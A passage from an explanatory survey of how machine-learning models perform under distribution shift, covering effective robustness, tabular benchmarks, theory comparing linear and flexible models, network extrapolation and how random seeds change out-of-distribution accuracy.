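On ImageNet, the weakest models followed the networks' line less closely. A linear model on shrunken images and the other simple methods were fairly near the line for ImageNet-V2, sketches, artistic renderings and one set of video frames. The line predicted their accuracy less well on three other test sets, including one that shows household objects in unusual poses and settings.

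### Effective robustness

When a line like this exists, a model's effective robustness is the number of points by which its OOD accuracy lies above the line. In the invented example, suppose a new training method produces a model with 60% ID accuracy and 50% OOD accuracy. The line predicts 44% OOD accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is about 6 points. Its shift gap of 10 points is larger than the 95% model's gap of 5.7, but only the new model has higher OOD accuracy than the line predicts. A different model with 95% ID accuracy and 86% OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness of about −3 points.

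Miller and colleagues describe how making a model less accurate can raise its effective robustness. Suppose we replace a random half of the 95% model's answers with guesses in a ten-class task. Its accuracy is then 52.5% before the shift and about 49.7% after it. The line predicts only 36.8% after the shift, so the altered model has an effective robustness of 13 points, even though it is far less accurate than the original both before and after. Effective robustness is therefore informative only alongside plain OOD accuracy.

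A reliable line also simplifies model choice. If the expected shifts resemble those in the table, the model with the best ID accuracy will usually be the most accurate after the shift too. On images, that model is nearly always a deep network. A developer who chose a linear model there because simple models are supposed to handle shift better would lose accuracy both before and after the shift.

### Why there is a line, and when there isn't

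Standard theory does not predict such a regular pattern. Its best-known guarantees limit the gap between a model's ID and OOD accuracy based on how different the two distributions are, but any pattern within those limits is possible.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that does produce a line. Give every image a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and suppose the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ converts a probit back into a probability. If difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's average accuracy is

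Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the images in a second test set are harder on average, with mean μ′ and the same variance, every classifier's probit falls by the same amount, (μ′ − μ) / √(σ² + 1), whatever its skill. The result is a line with a slope of 1 and a negative intercept, as in the invented example. If the variance also changes, so does the slope. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration of how a line could arise and don't claim it is the true cause.

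In this model, the same images are hard for all classifiers. A linear classifier and a deep network then differ only in skill, so they lie on the same line. If a shift makes images harder for one kind of classifier than for another, the two kinds no longer lie on a single line.

Miller and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers. Suppose two classes form round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has ID accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. A shift multiplies the centres by α, pushes them a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. The new accuracy then satisfies

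probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

With thousands of input features, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to θ. The last term is then close to zero for every classifier, which leaves a line with slope α/γ. In a simulation with 100,000 features, nearest neighbours and a random-feature model also followed this line, although the proof does not cover them.

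The proof requires the spread of the data to change by the same factor in every direction, and the linear trend fails when it doesn't. Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, so noise of equal strength in all directions changes the shape of their distribution. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise with the same pattern of variation as the images. In a theoretical model of equal-strength noise, a ridge penalty makes a linear classifier more robust than its ID accuracy would suggest, so regularisation can affect robustness to shift when the linear trend fails.

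The linear relationship also breaks down under some natural shifts. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data. The relationship also breaks down when an adversary designs the shift to exploit particular models. It could turn negative if models improved their ID accuracy by relying on a cue whose correlation with the label reversed after the shift.

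### What broad pretraining changes

The models on a shared line were all trained only on the ID training data, or performed as if they had been. Pretraining on other data can move a model off the line, but often doesn't. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images. These networks were more accurate before and after the shift than networks trained from scratch, but they lay on the same line, so their effective robustness was about zero. On the wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks lay on a separate line. Miller and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that pretraining on ImageNet made the networks better at handling varied camera angles. This would help when a camera is in a new place, but less with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

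Networks that never trained on CIFAR-10 followed a separate line, with a smaller drop in accuracy from the old test set to the rebuilt one. CIFAR-10's classes also occur in ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet can label CIFAR-10 pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot prediction. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the rebuilt set's images being harder for current methods in general.

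CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. It can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. On ImageNet, two CLIP models with zero-shot accuracy of around 60% were clearly above the line on every natural shift that Miller and colleagues tested, but on CIFAR-10 they were only slightly above it. Fitting CLIP to the task, for example with a linear probe, generally brings it closer to the line.

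These gains are real for anyone who uses the model, but they are hard to interpret as resistance to new conditions. The training data contains 400 million web images, so many pictures that count as OOD for an ImageNet network may resemble images CLIP was trained on. In the theory above, such data can carry information about the direction of the shift, Δ, and a model with this information need not stay on the line. The experiments show that broad pretraining can lift a network above the line, but they date from 2021 or earlier, so we can't infer from them how large the remaining gap is in the vision models of 2026. A linear model can't benefit from such pretraining in a comparable way unless it uses a pretrained network's features instead of raw pixels.

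### Tables of data

Hospitals, banks and governments mostly make predictions from tables, where the choice between a linear model and a network is less settled than it is for images. Gardner and colleagues' TableShift benchmark covers 15 yes-or-no predictions. Its baseline accuracy losses under shift come from tuned tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. These models lost 1.25 points of accuracy when predicting income in a new region of the United States and 34.49 points when predicting pupils' next answers at new schools. The median loss was 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which a tuned model showed a clear loss, so the benchmark's average probably overstates the loss on a typical table.

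Much of the difference between tasks came from changes in how common the outcome was. ID accuracy and the size of that change together explained 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. None of the 19 methods, which included specialised networks and techniques meant to improve robustness, consistently beat the ordinary baselines. Some of the robustness techniques shrank the shift gap but also lowered ID accuracy, which is another reason not to choose a model by its gap alone.

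In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer pretrained networks for tables, including four versions of TabPFN, on three TableShift tasks. They report AUC losses of 0.003 to 0.060, although their plots also show a few slight improvements. Models that scored higher in-distribution also tended to score higher out-of-distribution, and none had a consistent advantage under shift.

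Those losses are not directly comparable with TableShift's much larger ones, because they are in AUC rather than accuracy. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it does not change when only the frequency of the outcome changes. That frequency changes a lot in one of the three tasks, the repayment of home-equity loans, and a tuned tree ensemble lost 22.58 points of accuracy there. A small loss of AUC on that task therefore does not mean that accuracy held up. The task's ID test set also had only 278 rows, too few to measure AUC to within a few hundredths.

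Loza and colleagues also compare models by type of pretraining data, but this comparison is unreliable. For example, they group Google's TabFM with models pretrained on real tables but elsewhere describe it as trained on synthetic ones.

Neither study includes a linear model, but in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared logistic regression with 21 other methods, including a plain neural network and tree ensembles. They tried 200 settings of each method on seven shifts. They also estimated how much of the loss came from concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. To do this, they compared each model's performance in the two populations on the kinds of input common in both. If a model still does worse on those inputs, a change in the inputs can't be the reason.

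| Prediction | Shift | Loss of the best XGBoost model, in points | Share due to concept shift | R² across all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Taxi journeys | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
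| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |

XGBoost is a tree ensemble. The researchers created the shift in the first row artificially by changing the mix of ages within California. ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy fairly well in the two rows where most of the loss comes from changes in the inputs, but poorly in most of the others, and hardly at all for road accidents. The pattern is loose, since the taxi data have the largest share of concept shift but still the third-highest R².

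This is compatible with the correlation of 0.81 in TableShift because Gardner and colleagues pooled 15 tasks. Tasks that are easy before a shift are often easy afterwards, which produces a correlation even if a model's accuracy before the shift doesn't predict its accuracy afterwards within each task. Liu and colleagues measured the relationship within one shift at a time, which is the relevant measure for someone choosing a model for one job.

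Images and tables may differ here because of where the labels come from. People label a photograph by looking at it, so the pixels contain most of what determines the label. A table of census answers leaves out much of what determines a person's income, and the missing factors can vary from place to place. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why concept shift is so common in tables. Concept shift accounted for most of the loss in over 80% of 169 pairs of places or times in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points.

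The ranking of methods changed substantially from one shift to the next. The methods included logistic regression and the plain neural network, and the results give no general reason to expect either to hold up better on a new tabular dataset. The losses listed above are XGBoost's, so they don't show how many points a linear model would have lost.

An XGBoost model trained in California to predict income lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added a census answer on how well each person speaks English to the data, the loss fell to 2.1 points.

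## When does theory say a linear model should transfer better?

Concept shift caused much of the performance loss in the tabular datasets that Liu and colleagues studied. Lin and colleagues think a linear model can transfer better under this kind of shift. Proposition 1 of their October 2026 preprint gives an exact condition for when it does, for models that predict a number and are scored by squared error.

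### When a learned curve does not carry over

Take two hospitals, one that supplied the training data and a new one. Let m_s(X) be the average outcome for patients with inputs X at the training hospital, and m_t(X) the average for such patients at the new one. Proposition 1 assumes the following:

- The inputs X have the same distribution at both hospitals, so the only change is concept shift.
- The averages split into m_s = ℓ + g_s and m_t = ℓ + g_t. The linear function ℓ is the same at both hospitals, but the curves g_s and g_t may differ.
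- The curves have no linear part left in them, which means that the average of g_s(X)q(X) is zero for every linear function q, and likewise for g_t.
- Individual outcomes scatter around these averages with a mean deviation of zero at every X.
- All the functions have a finite average square, and the linear functions, which are the same set at both hospitals, form a closed space. This technical condition guarantees that a best linear fit exists.

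Both models are idealised. The flexible one has learned the training hospital perfectly and predicts ℓ + g_s, while the linear one predicts ℓ. At the new hospital, the linear model misses the whole of g_t and the flexible model misses g_t − g_s, so their errors are

linear: E[g_t²] + noise

flexible: E[(g_t − g_s)²] + noise

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

flexible − linear = E[g_s²] − 2E[g_s g_t]

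The linear model is therefore more accurate at the new hospital whenever

E[g_s g_t] / E[g_s²] < 1/2

The ratio on the left measures how much of the training curve is also present at the new hospital. It is 1 if the full curve is present, 0 if nothing like it is, and negative if the curve is inverted.

For a worked example, let X follow a standard normal distribution, let g_s = X² − 1, and let g_t = c(X² − 1). The curve X² − 1 has no linear part, and its average square is 2. The flexible model's error minus the linear model's is then 2 − 4c, and the two tie at c = 1/2. These are their errors beyond the unavoidable noise:

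| c | Linear model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 8 |

The flexible model outperforms the linear model by 2 at the training hospital whatever the value of c, so no amount of testing there can show which row of the table applies.

The example also shows that a straight line is rarely the best model when the curve is unstable. A model that keeps a fraction w of the training curve has an error of 2(c − w)² at the new hospital, which is zero when w = c. So for any c between 0 and 1, some partly curved model beats both models in the table. Lin and colleagues accept that linearity is only one option on a scale, with smooth curves, a few interactions or shallow decision trees as intermediate choices. But choosing the best w requires knowing c, and nobody knows c without data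 from somewhere other than the training hospital.

### Small samples and missing information

Real models also make estimation errors, because they learn from limited data. Let V_F and V_L be the average squared estimation errors of the flexible and the linear model. The linear model then wins whenever

E[g_s g_t] / E[g_s²] < 1/2 + (V_F − V_L) / (2E[g_s²])

In the example above, if the flexible model's estimation error exceeds the linear model's by 0.8, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.8/4 = 0.7. At c = 0.6, the flexible model would be ahead by 0.4 with perfect learning, but with this estimation error it is behind by 0.4.

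This formula holds only if the estimation errors cancel out on average against the curves they are added to. Lin and colleagues describe this as a strong assumption, especially for the flexible model. A well-regularised flexible model may also have hardly more estimation error than a linear one, which would keep the threshold near 1/2.

Lin and colleagues suggest that unstable curves can come from factors missing from the data. Suppose an unrecorded factor U affects the outcome with a constant strength a, so that Y = ℓ₀(X) + aU + noise. A model that sees only X can do no better than

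E[Y | X] = ℓ₀(X) + a E[U | X]

The last term depends on how U is related to X, which can differ between hospitals even when a is the same. Suppose nurses at the training hospital give extra care to patients whose blood pressure is unusually high or low, and the records leave this out. Extra care improves recovery, so patients at both extremes recover better than their condition would suggest. A flexible model learns this U-shaped curve. If the new hospital gives the same amount of extra care to patients chosen at random, the curve disappears there, and the flexible model overestimates recovery at the extremes.

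If the new hospital instead gives the extra care only to patients with high blood pressure, part of the change is linear, and the linear model goes wrong as well. Missing information favours a linear model only when the link between recorded and unrecorded factors changes, and only to the extent that this change is nonlinear.

Poor measurement can also weaken the curved part of a relationship more than the linear part. Lin and colleagues cite a known result for a true state and a measurement that are jointly normal with correlation r. When a model uses the measurement instead of the true state, the linear part of the relationship is multiplied by r, the quadratic part by r² and the cubic part by r³. With r = 0.5, half of the linear part remains, but only a quarter of the quadratic part and an eighth of the cubic. Curvature this weak is hard to estimate from a small sample. Poor measurement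 does not make the relationship linear, though, since a purely quadratic relationship stays quadratic and only gets weaker.

Lin and colleagues don't measure the ratio in real data, and their proposition doesn't cover yes-or-no predictions scored by accuracy, which most of the comparisons in the previous section use.

### More data can hurt a linear model

The same threshold of one half appears in a fully linear model of concept shift. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) derives the exact error of ridge regression when the true coefficients change from β during training to β′ in use. The features are assumed for now to be uncorrelated, each with variance 1.

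With no training data, ridge regression sets every coefficient to zero, and its error beyond the noise is ‖β′‖². With unlimited data, it learns β exactly, and its error is ‖β′ − β‖². Comparing the two shows that unlimited data beat no data only if

β·β′ / ‖β‖² > 1/2

This is the ratio from Proposition 1 with coefficients in place of curves. Nguyen and colleagues used the optimal penalty for the training distribution, which removes the double descent peak. As the sample grows, the error then falls steadily above the threshold and rises steadily below it. The amount of label noise does not change the threshold.

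Suppose ten features matter equally in training, and some of them lose all connection with the outcome after the shift. If eight features keep their connection, the error after the shift falls from 0.8 with no training data to 0.2 with unlimited data, in units of ‖β‖². If only three keep it, the error rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so a model that ignored every feature and predicted the average would have a lower error than a linear model trained on unlimited data. Leaving out an unstable relationship can therefore reduce error whether the relationship is curved or straight, but a linear model leaves out only the curved ones. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which applies similar theory to investment returns, likewise finds in its simplest case that the error grows with the change in each coefficient.

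When features differ in variance, adding training data can lower error under the shift at some sample sizes and raise it at others. A model learns the effects of high-variance features from few examples but needs many more for low-variance ones. If the shift affects the low-variance features strongly enough, error first falls and then rises as the sample grows. If it affects the high-variance features, error can rise at first and fall later.

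Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea using logistic regression on MNIST digits and a similar set of clothing images. They broke each test image into components and shuffled the low-variance components between images, so that those components were unrelated to the label. When few components remained intact, models trained on more images were less accurate than models trained on fewer. The results match the theory only in their general pattern, and the shift was artificial. Their theory also assumes a single sudden shift, whereas many real shifts are gradual.

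### Straight lines outside their range

Proposition 1 assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both settings. If that distribution changes, a linear model can fail even when the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same.

Suppose y = x² without noise, and inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best straight line is x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.006. Someone who saw only this range might reasonably conclude that the relationship was close to linear. If the inputs are instead spread evenly from 1 to 2, the same line has a mean squared error of about 1.34, 241 times as large. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4.

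The best line on the new range is 3x − 13/6. Its slope is three times the old one, although the relationship has not changed. Someone comparing the two fitted slopes could easily mistake this covariate shift for concept shift. As Lin and colleagues point out, the slope of the best line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the data come from.

A quadratic model would have had no error on either range, but flexibility alone does not guarantee better transfer. Outside the training range of the ten-point example, the cubic was further from the sine than the straight line was.

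### What networks do outside the training range

A ReLU network, which replaces negative values with zero between layers, divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function within each. An input moving away from the training data in a straight line eventually stops crossing into new regions. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approach a straight line as the input moves out of the training range along any direction from the origin.

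A ReLU network trained on y = x² from 0 to 1 would therefore follow the curve closely inside that range and become nearly straight outside it. If it continued at the curve's slope at x = 1, it would predict 3 at x = 2, and its mean squared error from 1 to 2 would be 0.2, compared with 1.34 for the linear model. The theorem does not guarantee this exact slope, so a real network could do better or worse. When the true function is linear, ReLU networks generally extrapolate well in the same paper's experiments. A linear model then has little advantage outside the training range, except that it needs less data to find the line.

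The straight pieces create a different problem for classifiers. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that if almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the probability the network assigns to one class approaches 100%, however little the input resembles the training data. This happens because every class's score eventually changes at a constant rate, so the class whose score rises fastest pulls ahead without limit. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the outer regions.

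Logistic regression is also overconfident about extreme inputs. With s = 2x, it gives a probability of 88% at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 5, even if no training example had an x above 1. Hein and colleagues also prove that a classifier can avoid this problem. If its features measure how close an input is to each training example, they all approach zero far from the data, and the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

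Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum and so an image cannot be scaled up forever. An unfamiliar image usually has ordinary pixel values in an unusual arrangement. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) studied inputs like these, including rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches, as well as product reviews from unfamiliar writers. On eight datasets, they found that the networks' predictions moved towards a constant value as the inputs became less like the training data.

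On unfamiliar inputs, the networks' predictions drifted towards a value close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. In classification, this best constant prediction is the share of each class in the training data, so a network trained on ten equally common classes drifts towards 10% for each. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the network's weights, which respond strongly to combinations of features that were common in training. Unfamiliar inputs match these combinations less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms determine most of the output. In the networks they examined, these terms alone produced nearly the best constant prediction.

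This drift usefully lowers a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it does not make the predictions correct. A model whose output no longer depends on its input is no more accurate than always guessing the most common class. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network. Their proof covers only a simplified type of network, and in the experiments the pattern is only a tendency.

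### Networks that infer a line from examples

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can also work out a rule from examples in their input without any change to their weights. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to do this with linear functions. Each input listed several values of x with the matching values of ax + b, and the transformer had to predict the result for a new x. During training, a, b and the x values all came from a standard normal distribution.

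On new sequences from the same distribution, the error was close to zero. It rose once a and b came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 2. A single large x could also disrupt a whole sequence. For the function f(x) = x, one transformer received these inputs:

| Input | Correct answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −1.21 |
| −1.09 | −1.09 | −0.28 |
| 0.78 | 0.78 | 2.15 |
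| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Ordinary least squares would solve this task exactly from any two different points, whatever their size, because two points on a line determine it.

Naim and colleagues attribute much of the error to softmax, the formula that sets how much weight a transformer gives to each part of its input. Softmax raises e to the power of each part's score, then divides each result by their total. With five parts, a part that scores 4 points above each of the others gets at least 93% of the weight. A very large number in the input tends to produce a very large score, which leaves almost no weight for the remaining examples. Replacing softmax with a formula that grows more slowly reduced the errors, but the transformers still did poorly when the inputs and the functions both changed a lot.

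Large numbers can't be the whole explanation. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), a transformer trained on x between 0 and 1 was much less accurate on x between −1 and 0, where the numbers are no larger in magnitude. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that adding ten correct but out-of-range examples to the usual twenty worsened predictions even within the normal range, including for types of function the transformer had seen in training.

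These results apply to transformers that infer a numerical rule from examples, most of them small and trained only for that task. They don't contradict the finding that an ordinary ReLU network extrapolates a linear function well, because that network learns one function through its weights. In the transformers' task, a new sequence can lie outside the training range even when the function is a line. Naim and colleagues also tested LLaMA 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and it did worse on the linear task than their small transformers. This is weak evidence about the language models of 2026, because it comes from one older model answering a text prompt.

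### When the inputs change, do extra parameters help?

People who expect simple models to transfer better often assume that every additional parameter is another thing that can go wrong. The theory of covariate shift gives this only limited support. Even a linear model with the right features can lose accuracy under covariate shift, as Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, show for ordinary linear regression. Suppose the true function is linear and does not change, and there are p features, n examples and noise of variance σ². The error beyond the noise is then

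σ² × p/(n − p − 1) × average of (new variance / training variance)

where the average runs over the separate directions in which the training data vary. A direction with little variation in training gives the model little to learn from, so its coefficient is uncertain. This does no harm until the model meets data that vary a lot in that direction.

With 100 features and 201 examples, the middle factor is exactly 1. Let half of the directions have a variance of 1.8 in training and the other half 0.2. These are the errors for four kinds of new data with the same total variance:

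| New variances | Error, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 (no shift) | 1.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.56 |

The error more than quadruples when the two halves swap places, even though the model has the correct form and the relationship is unchanged. In the last row, the shift makes prediction easier because the new data vary only where the model had plenty of training data.

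Tripuraneni and colleagues then studied random-feature models like the one in the double descent experiment on MNIST. They proved that once such a model has more features than training examples and fits the data exactly, adding features never increases its error under shift or the difference in error between a harder and an easier shift. Larger models in this family are therefore at least as robust as smaller ones, and usually more robust.

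In their theory, error after the shift is also linearly related to error before it as the number of features changes. Under a hard shift, the slope is at least 1, so lowering the error before the shift lowers the error after it by at least as much. Recht and colleagues also measured slopes above 1 on their rebuilt image test sets, but for accuracy rather than squared error.

The proofs assume normally distributed inputs with the same total variance before and after the shift, and some fail without further conditions. For instance, when the labels are very noisy, a shift that should make prediction easier can raise the error. The theory also assumes fixed random features, so it does not cover networks that learn their features. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) counts only two articles on how random-feature ridge regression performs out of distribution, and argues that concept shift deserves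 at least as much study as covariate shift.

In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar and colleagues found that the direction of the shift matters as much as the size of the model. They studied linear models that meet the conditions for benign overfitting. Suppose a shift multiplies the variance of the k strong directions by α and that of the many weak ones by β. Up to constant factors, the error due to noise changes from

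σ² (k/n + n/R) to σ² (αk/n + βn/R)

where R is again the effective number of weak directions. The table continues the earlier example of 1,000 training examples and ten strong features, with σ² = 1 and weak features of equal variance:

| Weak features | No shift | Strong × 2, weak × 0.1 | Strong × 0.1, weak × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
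| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

With 2,000 weak features, the shift in the third column reduces the error and the shift in the last column doubles it. With a million, the effects are reversed. Whether a given shift does harm therefore depends on how many weak features the model has. Adding more lowers the error in every column, but it protects only against changes in the weak directions and leaves the term αk/n unchanged.

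Mallinar and colleagues also saw this pattern in real images. They fitted a linear model exactly to a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and tested it on altered pictures. The model did better on blurred pictures, which have less variance in the weak directions, than on the originals. It did worse when the pictures had added random noise, which increases that variance.

They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on 200 examples until the networks fitted them almost exactly. With 2,000 input features, the networks responded to helpful and harmful shifts much as the linear theory predicts. With 20 input features, both kinds of shift raised the error. Widening the layers from 512 units to 2,048 changed neither result, so the results depended on the number of input features per example rather than the number of parameters. Most practical networks have more training examples than input features, and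 larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 also did not follow the linear pattern.

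## Why can two networks trained the same way behave differently after a shift?

A deep network's starting weights and the order of its training examples are random. A number called the random seed determines both, so training with the same code and data but a different seed produces a different network. The two networks usually have almost the same ID accuracy but can differ widely in OOD accuracy.

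### Many models with the same test score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that predict new ID data about equally well. These models may behave very differently after a shift, but they can't be distinguished by an ID test, so which one the developer ends up with is arbitrary. Other researchers call such a set of models a Rashomon set, and use the term predictive multiplicity when models in the set make conflicting predictions.

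The problem also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from a standard model of epidemics, in which each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The values β = 0.5 and D = 4 give a rate of 0.25 a day, and so do β = 0.35 and D = 10. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and 36% in the second. When they fitted the model to early data, starting the fit from different values of D, some of the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

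In an underspecified problem, some of the models with the best ID accuracy also work well after the shift, but nothing in the training procedure favours them. A developer could then improve OOD accuracy without giving up any ID accuracy. If the training data instead conflict with the intended use, every accurate model has the same flaw. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have had lower ID accuracy.

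### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same network several times with different random seeds. They checked that the copies had nearly equal ID accuracy, then compared them on stress tests, which probe for particular weaknesses. If the copies' scores on a stress test vary widely and ID accuracy does not predict which copies do well, the training procedure is underspecified.

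For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on another 300 million images. BiT's copies all started from the same pretrained weights. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in points:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
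| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual poses and settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their accuracies on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would typically be about 11 points apart. But accuracy fell by an average of 56 points on these images, so most of the drop was common to all copies. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images showed no clear correlation with its accuracy on corrupted ones. Pretraining made BiT more accurate on every test, but its copies varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed.

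The medical tests used fewer copies. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning. Their AUC varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, but sample size alone would not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the familiar cameras but differed in reliability for the new one. The evidence from a network for skin conditions was weaker, because only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation between copies than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03).

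D'Amour and colleagues also studied networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that are not directly relevant to the diagnosis. When they moved early-morning records to the night, one network lost 1,700 warnings and a second, which differed only in its seed, lost 1,663. Only 646 of the lost warnings were the same for both networks. A network trained without the time of day matched the others on ID data, so accurate prediction did not require that input. However, its internal features still predicted the time of day with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the records carry the same information.

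### Lucky seeds and real differences

Some of the variation in test accuracy between seeds comes from which images happen to be in the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart on the test set. Training many networks and keeping the best would probably help little on new images, because when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The standard deviation across runs was 0.15 points on the test set, but Jordan estimates that it would be about 0.03 points on unlimited in-distribution data.

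For yes-or-no predictions, Jordan derives a rule for how much equally good networks will differ on n test examples:

standard deviation ≈ √(error rate / 2n)

With a 10% error rate and 200 test patients, the expected standard deviation in accuracy between seeds is about 1.6 points, so a difference of a point or two on such a small in-distribution (ID) test set means very little. This estimate assumes that when, say, 30% of runs put a case in some class, about 30% of such cases belong to it. That is roughly true of ID data but may not hold after a shift.

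Jordan then trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the real differences in their accuracy. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images, 0.071 on the rebuilt test set ImageNet-V2, and 0.257 on sketches. The variation between seeds was more than seven times as large on sketches as on ordinary images, but still small. Jordan does not know why shifts increase the variation.

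### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found much larger differences on a language task. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language network, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training set, MNLI. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

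On ordinary MNLI examples, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that penalises shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. That works on many MNLI examples, but it would mean that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". These are some of the results on HANS examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

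| Type of example | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" added | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types using this shortcut | 5% | 28% | 55% |

HANS, a test on which guessing would be right half the time, shows both a failure common to all copies and variation between them. Every copy failed on passive sentences, but the seed greatly affected accuracy when subjects and objects were swapped. Accuracy was fairly consistent in the other five of HANS's six main categories.

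McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different sets of weights that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one it reaches. Later work, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. It found that the copies that did well on these examples and those that used the shortcut lie in separate low-error regions, with higher error between them.

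D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. The pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed both affected the stress-test scores. Seeds can also matter on ID data when fine-tuning is unstable. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the estimated real standard deviation between runs was 2.1 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT.

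### Tissue slides from an unseen hospital

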